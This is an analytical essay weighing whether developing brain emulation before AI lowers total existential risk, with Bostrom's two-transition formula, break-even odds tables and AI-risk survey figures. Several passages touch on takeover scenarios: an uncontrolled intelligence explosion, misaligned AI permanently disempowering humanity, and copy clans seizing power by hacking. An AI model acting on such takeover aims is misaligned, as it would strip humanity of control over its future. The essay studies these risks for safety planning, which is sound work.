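# Brain emulation first, then AI: comparing the risk of two transitions with the risk of one

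## Brain emulation, de novo AI and why the order matters

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a machine intelligence by copying a human brain into software. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, rebuild its network of nerve cells as a computer model and run the model. If everything worked, the result would have that person's memories, skills and character. Nobody has yet done this faithfully, even for a worm. AI companies instead design or train a system from scratch, without using any particular person's mind as a template.

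Some writers on catastrophic risk have thought brain emulations might be safer than de novo AI because they would start out with human motives. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 243), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that building emulations would not stop anyone from building AI afterwards. A world that develops emulations first would therefore probably go through two dangerous transitions, instead of the one faced by a world that goes straight to AI. Developing emulations first is safer only if it reduces the risk of the AI transition by more than the risk it adds.

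### What counts as an emulation

Bostrom describes the procedure on page 30 of the book. A machine cuts a preserved brain into thin slices and images them, which destroys the original. Software then traces the nerve cells and their connections through the images, and matches each piece with an existing mathematical model of that type of cell. Finally, a powerful computer runs the assembled network, which might inhabit a virtual world or act through a robot body. Engineers could copy the brain's intelligence this way without a theory of how thinking works, but they would need good models of the components and an enormous amount of scanning and computing.

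*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches the original's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write very much like the diarist without being an emulation, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

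Bostrom's own test, on page 33, is looser and requires only that the copy preserve enough of the brain's workings to do intellectual work. He distinguishes three grades of emulation. A high-fidelity emulation has the knowledge, skills and values of the original. A distorted one can do mostly the same work but has some non-human dispositions. A generic one resembles an infant and has to learn everything again. He expects the first emulations to be of a lower grade. This weakens the safety case for emulation, because most of the supposed advantage depends on copying a person's motives, and a distorted copy could do a person's job without having that person's scruples. From here on, "emulation" means software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to reproduce both its abilities and its motives.

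De novo AI, which Bostrom calls synthetic AI, is machine intelligence that people design or train from scratch. The diary model is de novo AI, however human it sounds. Bostrom warns on page 29 that such systems need not resemble human minds at all, and that their goals could be very different from ours unless someone makes an effort to prevent this.

Neuromorphic AI lies between emulation and de novo AI. It uses some of the brain's organisation without copying anyone's mind. Its boundary with emulation is blurry, and in a note to his chapter 14 Bostrom suggests drawing it by whether the system reproduces the values, or the whole range of mental tendencies, of some individual or at least of a generic human being. A neuromorphic system does not, so it would lack human motives by default. Research aimed at emulation might produce such a system by accident, which matters a good deal to anyone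 considering funding that research.

Neuroscientists now have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong drafted with the help of an AI model, forecasts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and concludes that emulation is unlikely to get there first. The AI dates are one person's forecast, but the difference in maturity between the two fields is hard to dispute. Somebody might therefore try to make emulation come first, or it might happen if AI stalled or governments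 held it back, but one should not expect it by default.

The order could also be mixed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI might develop emulation technology, and that emulations might then help to build the more advanced AI. The LessWrong post estimates that even with superintelligent help, a first human emulation would take about six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically over a year, because tissue has to be physically prepared and scanned and the methods tested on mice first. Developers would have to keep AI at a manageable level for all that time.

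### Existential catastrophe, and two ways of running a risk

The risk in both orders is existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He sorts such outcomes into four classes: humanity dies out, survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them. Technological maturity means something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

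In this definition, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so a future in which emulated people outlived biological ones would not automatically be a catastrophe. That would depend on what kind of life the emulated people led. The definition also doesn't require anyone to die. Billions of copied minds living under a tyranny that could never be overthrown would qualify.

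Bostrom uses the probability of such an outcome to mean the degree of belief that a reasonable observer should have in it on present evidence. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether a lion is inside. Every probability in the comparison of the two orders is of this kind, because nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened.

On pages 233 and 234 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which attaches to a transition and disappears once the transition is over. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs a state risk, because the longer he stays up, the likelier a sniper is to hit him. Humanity runs a state risk from asteroids and, as long as there is no authority above the nations, from nuclear war. The standard example of step risk is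 crossing a minefield, where running at double speed does not halve the danger. Bostrom thinks the creation of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one, might be a step risk if it happened fast. The danger would then depend much more on how well people had prepared than on whether the takeoff lasted milliseconds or hours.

Someone exposed to a state risk should leave quickly if there is somewhere safer to go, whereas someone facing a minefield should take as long as they need to plan the route. Bostrom judges humanity's present state risk to be low, so he thinks a decade's delay would add little exposure and could allow valuable preparation for the steps ahead.

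In *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2015) reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei to the view that the exposure is so small. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some stage between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to get past. If that stage lies ahead of us, AI is a poor candidate for it, because a superintelligence colonising the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation doing the same. The danger would more probably come from something else that strikes before AI arrives. But the hard stage may be behind us, at the origin of life for example, and as one commenter on the notes observed, an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading through space. The objection gives some reason to doubt that waiting adds little risk, though hardly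 enough to overturn the view that the big steps carry most of the risk.

In these terms, going straight to AI means crossing one minefield. Emulation-first means crossing two, with a stretch above the parapet in between.

### The earlier argument about nanotechnology

The reasoning about order is older than the book and was first about molecular nanotechnology, machines that could build things to atomic precision, including, in the worst case, devices that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could design defences quickly, shortening the vulnerable period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

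The argument depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence is coming sooner or later whatever anyone does. If so, its dangers appear in either order, while nanotechnology's dangers appear at full strength only if nanotechnology comes first. The conclusion holds even if superintelligence is much more dangerous than nanotechnology, since putting it second does not avoid it. On pages 230 and 231 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends the argument to other hazards. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do, and if it became a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, it could also end wars and technology races.

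Bostrom then qualifies this argument, which assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. He thinks the risk probably falls over a few decades, as researchers make progress on the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence from acting against its makers' interests) and perhaps as institutions improve. Developing superintelligence before brain emulation means facing it earlier, with less preparation.

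In his fifth note to chapter 14, he raises a further objection, that an easier challenge might be good practice for a harder one. Nanotechnology is a less bewildering threat than a superhuman mind, and coping with it could force countries to cooperate, build better institutions and think more maturely about global strategy. He gives no verdict and says each case would have to be examined in detail. For nanotechnology, he lists some of those details, including faster computer hardware, cheap manufacturing, the spread of surveillance, the chance that one power becomes dominant, and an easier path to both neuromorphic AI and emulation. Several of these could make the later transition worse.

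Emulation was part of the argument from the start. *Existential Risks* holds that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, with one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence be reached by "uploading", an older word for emulation, then nanotechnology may be wanted first, because it would greatly help with uploading. When to want nanotechnology therefore depended in part on whether emulation was the safer route to superintelligence.

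### Why emulation probably means two waves

The argument works slightly differently for emulation than for nanotechnology, because a superintelligence would protect people against nanotechnology but make emulation largely pointless. Bostrom writes on page 243 that once mature AI exists, emulations are obsolete except as a way of preserving individual human minds, and that a superintelligence that had turned out well could presumably oversee that use without much danger. Emulations would not make AI obsolete, because a world full of them would still have reasons to build it.

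He gives those reasons in note 23. Human minds pass on what they know slowly, through language, whereas copies of one AI program could transfer skills and information to each other directly. An AI need not carry the machinery that helped our ancestors with problems that don't exist inside a computer. Its designers could use fast serial processing, which brains lack, and add modules built for symbolic reasoning, data mining or planning. Some advantages are not technical. A company could patent an AI more easily, and it would face fewer of the moral difficulties that come with owning and running a copy of a person. The moral reason could be a strong one, because the more seriously an emulation society took the rights of emulations, the more commercially appealing it would be to use AI workers that might have no rights.

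A diagram on the same page compares the two orders. The AI-first path has one risky transition, while the emulation-first path has two, first to emulation and then to AI. According to the caption, the total risk of the emulation-first path is the sum of the two risks, with the second counted only if humanity gets through the first.

Salamon reaches the same conclusion from the supply side. She says whole brain emulation "is not a stable state" because if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. The world would move on to either AI or some lasting halt in research. Other developments would also make emulation unstable. Operators could try out variations on an emulated brain and copy the best one across all the available hardware. They could save a worker at a moment of peak productivity and restart from that point whenever it faded. A clan of copies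 of one person might take over, by economic means or by hacking.

Her remark about a halt in research points to the main way the second wave might never come. If emulations, or the people controlling them, set up an authority strong enough to forbid AI for good, there would be no AI transition to survive. But a permanent ban might itself fall under Bostrom's second class of catastrophe, since one route to stagnation he mentions is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Whether it did would depend on what else the ban stopped. A civilisation of emulations that settled other star systems but did not build one kind of mind would have lost much less than one that stopped all technological change. A ban that lasted only until the control problem was solved would only delay the second transition.

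It might also be hard to tell when the second transition began. Salamon notes that emulations could try to enhance themselves by editing their own brains, and that edited brains can quickly become inhuman. A population that kept doing this could become something very like de novo AI without anyone having built it, and the transition would still be dangerous.

Emulation differs most sharply from nanotechnology in that it may well make the later transition to AI safer. Nanotechnology offered superintelligence research little beyond faster computers, whereas emulations could work on the control problem at digital speed and in large numbers. The objection in Bostrom's fifth note, that an easier challenge might prepare us for a harder one, therefore has more force here than in the case he wrote it for. With that in mind, Salamon thinks humanity's chances are probably better if emulation comes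 first. Bostrom agrees that the AI transition itself would probably be less risky after emulation, but once he adds the risk of getting to emulation, he finds it very unclear which path is more dangerous.

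## The formula for two transitions and the break-even point

On page 243 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the total risk of emulation-first a sum. His note 24, at the back of the book, gives the exact version. Let p1 be the probability of an existential catastrophe in the emulation transition, and p2 the probability of one in the later AI transition, given that the world came through the emulation transition. The chance that humanity fails at one step or the other is then

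p1 + (1 − p1) × p2

The factor 1 − p1 is the chance that emulations do not ruin humanity's future before AI arrives. Bostrom includes it because AI adds to the total risk only in that case.

### Why the plain sum overcounts

Suppose that each transition carries a 10% risk. (Percentages in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.) Of 100 worlds that develop emulation first, ten would fail in the emulation transition. The other ninety would go on to AI, and nine of those would fail. The total risk is 19%. Adding the two risks gives 20%, which is too high because it counts an AI failure in one of the ten worlds that had already failed.

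Adding the two risks overstates the total by p1 × p2, which hardly matters when the risks are small but does when they are large. If each transition carried a 50% risk, half the worlds would fail at emulation and half of the remainder at AI, for a total risk of 75%. The plain sum is 100%, which would mean certain failure, though a quarter of the worlds would get through both transitions. At 60% each, the sum is 120%, which is impossible for a probability, while the formula gives 84%.

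Page 243 is still correct if "the risk in the second transition" means the chance, seen from today, that things will go wrong at that stage. That chance already allows for the possibility of never getting that far, so one can add it to p1. Adding p2 instead gives the wrong total, because p2 is the risk as it would look to people between the two transitions. Anyone who asks how dangerous AI would be in a world full of emulations is asking for p2, so note 24 is the version to use.

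It is often easier to work with the chance of getting through both transitions safely, which is

(1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Salamon's talk describes four possible end states for history: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one, in which machines rapidly improve their own intelligence with nobody in charge of the result. She asks whether passing through a world of emulations makes us more or less likely to reach an end state we want. In symbols, she is asking whether (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) is larger or smaller than the chance of surviving a direct transition to AI.

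Each further danger adds a factor to the multiplication. In the mixed order, where a partly controlled AI invents emulation technology, the world would also have to survive that early AI. An illustrative 5% risk at that stage would raise the total risk in the first example from 19% to 23%. The danger that accumulates in the years between the two transitions would add another factor.

The factors can be multiplied in any order, so a risk of 10% followed by one of 30% leaves a 63% chance of survival, as does 30% followed by 10%. The order of two technologies therefore matters only if one of them changes or removes the risk of the other. Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology relied on one technology having this effect on the other but not the reverse.

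Multiplying probabilities usually requires the events to be independent. The calculation in note 24 doesn't, because p2 applies only to worlds that have already come through the emulation transition. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on risk and uncertainty about AI, explains a similar difference using layers of protection. In a pandemic, border closures and hand-washing each work whether or not the other is in place. In a model of AI risk by Cappelen and colleagues, each layer of safety matters only if the earlier ones have failed. Bostrom's second step is also defined conditionally, but a world has to get through both transitions, whereas one successful layer of protection is enough to save it.

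The conditional definition makes the formula exact but makes p2 harder to estimate, because p2 is the risk only among worlds that survive the first transition. A world that has handled emulations well may be more careful or better governed than the average world.

### How safe the later AI transition has to be

The AI-first path has a single risk, q, the probability of an existential catastrophe in the AI transition if no emulations come before it. Emulation-first is the safer order when

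p1 + (1 − p1) × p2 < q

Subtracting p1 from both sides and dividing by 1 − p1 gives the break-even condition:

p2 < (q − p1) / (1 − p1)

Suppose q, the risk of going straight to AI, is 50%, and p1, the risk of the emulation transition, is 10%. Of 100 worlds that go straight to AI, 50 fail. Of 100 worlds that develop emulations first, 10 fail in the emulation transition and 90 reach the AI transition. Emulation-first has the lower total risk if fewer than 40 of those 90 fail, which means emulations must reduce the risk of the AI transition from 50% to below about 44%.

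The emulation transition added ten points of risk, but the risk of the AI transition has to fall by fewer than six points to offset them. Half of the ten worlds that emulations ruined would have failed at AI anyway, so only five of the losses are additional, and a modest improvement across the ninety surviving worlds makes up for them.

If p1 is at least as large as q, no improvement in the AI transition can make emulation-first the safer order. Suppose the AI transition after emulation were perfectly safe. With p1 and q both at 10%, the two orders would be equally risky, and with p1 at 20% and q at 10%, emulation-first would be twice as dangerous. So one should ask whether the emulation transition is less dangerous than going straight to AI before asking what emulations could do for AI safety.

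Emulation-first is not necessarily safer than going straight to AI, even if emulations are safer than AI, because the break-even condition also depends on how much emulations reduce the later risk from AI. Suppose that p1 is 10% and q is 20%, so that emulation is half as dangerous as AI. If emulations did nothing to make AI safer, the total risk of emulation-first would be 28%, against 20% for going straight to AI.

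### The required reduction as a ratio of odds

The break-even condition limits p2, but it is more natural to ask how much emulations would have to reduce the risk of the AI transition. Let r be this proportional reduction, so that p2 = (1 − r) × q. For example, if q is 50% and r is 30%, p2 is 35%. The required reduction is the smallest r at which emulation-first is no riskier than AI-first.

Bostrom does not calculate this quantity. The derivation here starts from his note 24 and adds only the definition of r. Put (1 − r) × q in place of p2 and set the total equal to q:

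p1 + (1 − p1) × (1 − r) × q = q

Solving for r gives

r = [p1 × (1 − q)] / [q × (1 − p1)]

This is the same as

r = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of an event, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The required reduction is therefore the odds of catastrophe in the emulation transition divided by the odds of catastrophe in a direct transition to AI. If p1 is 10% and q is 50%, the odds are 1/9 and 1, so emulations have to cut the risk of the AI transition by one ninth, or 11%. This matches the earlier example, where the risk had to fall from 50% to 44%.

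The table gives the required reduction for illustrative values of the two risks, rounded to the nearest whole per cent.

| | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p1 = 5%** | 47% | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| **p1 = 10%** | 100% | 44% | 11% | 3% |
| **p1 = 20%** | impossible (225%) | 100% | 25% | 6% |

A required reduction of 100% means that emulations would have to make the AI transition perfectly safe just for the two orders to be equally risky. A reduction above 100% is impossible, since a risk can't fall below zero.

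In the row where the emulation transition carries a 10% risk, someone who thinks a direct AI transition is equally dangerous would need emulations to eliminate the AI risk entirely just to break even. If q is 20%, emulations would have to reduce the AI risk to 11%, and if q is 80%, only to 78%. So someone who thinks AI will probably kill us can accept a fairly dangerous emulation transition in return for a slight reduction in AI risk, while someone who thinks AI is a moderate risk needs emulation to be either very safe or very useful.

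The requirement falls so quickly because odds grow much faster than probabilities when the probabilities are high. Raising the AI risk from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds of catastrophe, from 1 to 4, and so divides the required reduction by four. When both risks are low, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so p1 divided by q gives a rough answer. For an emulation risk of 1% and an AI risk of 10%, the rough answer is 10% and the exact one is 9%.

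Adding the two risks, as the wording of page 243 suggests, would always give a required reduction of p1/q. If q is 80% and p1 is 10%, that is 12.5%, but the correct figure is under 3%. With the same p1 and a q of 20%, it is 50% instead of 44%. When p1 is smaller than q, the error always makes emulation-first look worse, and it is largest for pessimists about AI, who have the most reason to consider emulation-first.

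### What emulation-first gains and what it costs

The required reduction shows where the two orders are level, but not by how much one beats the other elsewhere. For that, subtract the total risk of emulation-first from q. After some cancelling, the gain from emulation-first is

r × q × (1 − p1) − p1 × (1 − q)

The part before the minus sign is the probability that emulations avert a catastrophe. This happens when the world gets through the emulation transition (probability 1 − p1), would have failed at AI without the emulations' help (probability q), and succeeds because of that help (a proportion r of those cases).

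The part after the minus sign is the probability that the emulation transition destroys a world (p1) that would have survived if AI had come first (1 − q). Worlds that fail at emulation and would also have failed at AI don't count on either side of the minus sign, because they are lost whichever transition comes first.

Suppose that 1,000 worlds face a 10% risk from emulation and a 50% risk from a direct transition to AI, and that having emulations first cuts the AI risk by 30%, to 35%. Emulation ruins 100 worlds, 50 of which would have survived a direct transition. A direct transition would have ruined 450 of the remaining 900, and emulations save 135 of those. The net gain is 85 worlds, so total risk falls from 50% to 41.5%.

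Keeping the same emulation risk and the same 30% reduction while changing q gives the following illustrative results, all in percentage points.

| Risk of going straight to AI (q) | Catastrophes averted | Worlds destroyed that AI-first would have spared | Net gain from emulation-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 9.0 | −6.3 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 8.0 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 13.5 | 5.0 | +8.5 |
| 80% | 21.6 | 2.0 | +19.6 |

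A higher q strengthens the case for emulation-first because there are more doomed worlds for the emulations to rescue and fewer safe ones for a failed emulation transition to spoil.

This account treats the two failures as independent, so that a world that would bungle the emulation transition is no more likely than any other to bungle AI. The total is correct even without that assumption, because r is defined as whatever makes (1 − r) × q equal to p2. But if reckless worlds tend to fail at both transitions, r also includes a selection effect, because the worlds that survive the emulation transition are less reckless on average. An estimate of r based on a list of the ways emulations could help would leave out that effect.

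With a perfect reduction, the gain is q − p1, the most that emulation-first can offer. For someone who puts q at 20% and p1 at 10%, the gain can reach ten percentage points only if emulations solve the control problem completely. If emulations did nothing for AI safety, r would be zero and the gain would be −p1 × (1 − q). Nanotechnology is in this position in Bostrom's argument. The loss shrinks as AI gets more dangerous, but it never becomes a gain. The reduction could also be negative, if a world of emulations raced towards AI more recklessly than ours would. Emulation-first would then add the risk of the first transition and also raise the risk from AI.

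Passing the break-even point by a small margin reduces total risk only slightly. Suppose that q is 80%, p1 is 10% and emulations cut the risk of AI by 5%, well above the 3% required. Total risk then falls by 1.6 percentage points, from 80% to 78.4%. That would save a great many lives in expectation, but it is far less than a pessimist might hope for after seeing the 3% in the table. This also helps to explain how a low required reduction can be compatible with scepticism about investing in emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the value of investing before human-level AI arrives is concentrated in a narrow scenario, where emulations make large cuts in existential risk and a worldwide moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. A pessimist needs only a small cut to break even, but justifying an investment takes a good deal more, because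 the gain counts only in the cases where emulation comes first.

### Catastrophes that are not equally bad

Both formulas add up probabilities, which makes sense only if the catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this assumption as a reasonable approximation. The permanent collapse of civilisation may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but that difference is small compared with the incalculable gap between either one and a future in which humanity reaches its full potential.

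The page makes an exception for hellish outcomes, which create suffering on an astronomical scale as well as destroying the value the future might have had. This matters because some failures of the emulation transition could be hellish. An unbreakable tyranny over billions of copied people might be far worse than a world with nobody in it. Salamon's list of endings separates totalitarianism from extinction, but the formula puts them in one category.

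As a rough correction, suppose that a catastrophe in the emulation transition would on average be twice as bad as one in the AI transition, measured by how far each falls short of a good future. Each failure of the emulation transition then counts as two. With p1 at 10%, the required reduction rises from 11% to 33% if q is 50%, and from 3% to 17% if q is 80%. The factor of two is illustrative, and the correction could go the other way, because a misaligned AI might also produce a hellish future. If both transitions had the same proportion of hellish failures, the formula would need no correction. But someone who thinks emulations are more likely to be enslaved than wiped out should not rely on the low figures at the right of the first table.

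*Total existential risk* also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's point that some dangerous technologies bring humanity closer to realising its potential. AI is the obvious example, and counting only its risks ignores this benefit. This would be a serious objection to using the formula to decide whether to build AI at all. It matters less when comparing two orders of development that both end in AI, since both offer most of the same benefits.

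### What "quite pessimistic" amounts to

Bostrom writes on page 244 that the emulation-first path should seem attractive "only if one is quite pessimistic" about the ability of biological humans to manage an AI transition. The formulas show roughly how pessimistic one has to be. Emulation-first is less risky when the odds of catastrophe in a direct AI transition exceed the odds for the emulation transition divided by r. If the emulation transition has a 10% risk and emulations cut the risk of AI by a tenth, q has to be above 53%, so one would have to believe that going straight to AI is more likely than not to end in catastrophe. The threshold falls to 31% if emulations cut the risk by a quarter, and to 18% if they halve it.

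So "quite pessimistic" is partly a judgement about r. Bostrom gives no figures for p1 or r, but his phrase fits someone who expects emulation to be fairly risky, to improve AI safety only modestly, or both. Someone who thought emulations would halve the danger of AI while posing little risk of their own could favour emulation-first without being especially pessimistic.

Bostrom does use a number for the risk of AI in note 31, where he discusses whether people alive today should want superintelligence sooner. He supposes a 20% risk of extinction from the intelligence explosion and says he picked the figure arbitrarily for illustration. It covers only extinction, and he did not intend it for this comparison, but it gives some idea of how large a reduction in risk a moderate estimate can require. If q is 20%, emulations would have to cut the risk of AI by 21% to offset an emulation risk of 5%,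 and by 44% to offset one of 10%.

The pessimism also has to be about AI in particular. Someone who thinks humanity is bad at handling any powerful technology should raise both p1 and q, and the required reduction depends only on the ratio of their odds. If p1 is 10% and q is 50%, the required reduction is 11%. Doubling the odds of both catastrophes raises them to 18% and 67%, but the required reduction is still 11%. It becomes much smaller for someone who believes that minds without human motives are much harder to manage than copies of people.

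Finally, Bostrom says that the pessimism has to hold even after considering that human nature or civilisation may have improved by the time AI arrives. The relevant q is the risk at the date when a direct transition would take place, given the safety research and institutions of that date. Suppose someone thinks that AI built next year would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, but that thirty years of preparation would reduce this to 50%. They should use 80% if they expect AI next year and 50% if they expect it in thirty years. With an emulation risk of 10%, the required reduction is 3% in the first case and 11% in the second.

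## The risk of going straight to AI

Emulation-first is safer only if its risk is lower than q, the risk of going straight to AI. Published estimates of the danger from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, but most are not estimates of q, so we can't simply put a middle value into the formula. They differ in what counts as a catastrophe and in the period they cover, and they are about the future that respondents expect, in which AI will probably arrive long before anyone can emulate a human brain.

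### What the surveys measured

The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the latest round it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About one in ten replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The most general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

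The previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The same wording drew a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a Harvard audience that gives these figures for comparison.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about disasters that AI might cause. The experts belong to its standing panel, LEAP, and the superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the forecasts for particular scenarios. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of an article by that news agency, contains the forecasts that were not tied to a scenario.

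| Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | 10% | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% | Insider.gr |
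| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 2.4% | Insider.gr |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance to a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, but 2% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by then. High probabilities for disasters with a low threshold are therefore no guide to q. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and humanity could recover from either.

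The LEAP question about a tenth of humanity has the same fault to a lesser degree. A plague that killed one person in eight would qualify even if civilisation recovered within a generation. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless would not qualify, although it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The AI Impacts wording is closer to q because it includes permanent disempowerment and sets no date.

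Adding a time limit seems to have changed AI researchers' answers less than one might expect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for a version of the 2023 question limited to the next hundred years, compared with 16.2% for the version without a limit. Who answers makes a larger difference. When the Harvard study put a nearly identical question to people attending a public event on AI risk, the mean was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but the question also contained a new parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

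Some of the highest figures come from people who have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) include two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date given, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they are not a random sample. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and heard disproportionately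 from safety teams, according to SMARTmania's Czech-language article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Even a single survey question has both a median and a mean answer. Someone who wants to weight every respondent's opinion equally should use the mean, which is the probability one gets by picking a respondent at random and adopting their view. The median ignores how worried the most worried respondents are. With an illustrative emulation risk of 5%, emulations would have to cut the AI risk by 47% if q is the latest median and by 23% if it is the latest mean.

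### From a headline figure to q

A forecast of AI catastrophe by a given date depends on both whether the AI transition happens by then and whether it goes badly, while q concerns only the second. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 50% chance of the transition happening by then, q is 5% divided by 50%, or 10%. Forecasters who doubt that advanced AI is coming soon may therefore seem less worried than they would be if they expected it soon.

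Another correction lowers the risk specific to AI-first. Members of the LEAP panel named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, as well as an AI that nobody could control, as ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity. People could do some of this with systems well short of human level, and a world that waited for emulations would have such systems too. Those dangers exist in both orders, so they should not count against AI-first alone. It is unclear how much of the headline estimate they account for. One respondent quoted by Insider.gr thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions, with AI perhaps in a supporting role.

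Neither correction deals with the larger difficulty, which is that the surveys average over futures in which emulation has no chance of coming first.

### How far behind emulation is

The largest brain whose wiring anyone has fully mapped is the fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, well under one per cent of a mouse brain.

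The worm's diagram, published in 1986, has 302 nerve cells. The fly's came 38 years later, so the size of the largest mapped brain doubled about every four years. At that rate, the first human map would arrive early in the twenty-second century. This estimate is crude because it rests on only two points, and imaging and automated tracing have improved a great deal lately. But to have a human map by 2042, the size would have to double about every ten months from now on. A map is also only part of the job, since the worm still hasn't been fully emulated forty years after its diagram was published.

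Slow progress on brain emulation so far may be a poor guide to when it will arrive. Katja Grace observed in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) that most technologies improve smoothly, but that emulation might produce an abrupt jump because engineers would be copying a finished design instead of working one out. She compared it to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology locked up nearby, where better lock-picking tools would yield nothing for years until one further improvement yielded everything. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that a big jump was particularly likely with emulation. He added that the same reasoning makes emulation somewhat unlikely, because there is a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it, and people would probably use what they learned along the way to build better AI. On his account, emulation arrives first if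 neuroscientists still understand the brain badly when scanners and computers become good enough to copy it.

AI has moved much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes what frontier systems had done by this year. For example, they had converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. The report estimates that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold each year.

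Experts disagree about when this will amount to human-level AI, and their answers again depend on the wording of the question. The AI Impacts researchers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098. They answered in late 2024, before any of the feats on this year's DeepMind list. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median LEAP expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI at about human level, by 2050. Alliancy's French-language *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. More than half thought that AGI still needs a technological breakthrough, though some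 thought that it already exists.

Even on the sceptical dates for AI, emulation has little time to arrive first. Unless emulation jumps ahead in the way Grace described, it comes first only if AI takes much longer than most researchers expect or if governments stop AI development for decades. Bostrom similarly argues on page 245 of *Superintelligence* that speeding up emulation matters mainly if machine intelligence comes late. If AI is ten years away, emulation would still arrive after it even if a programme brought emulation forward by twenty years.

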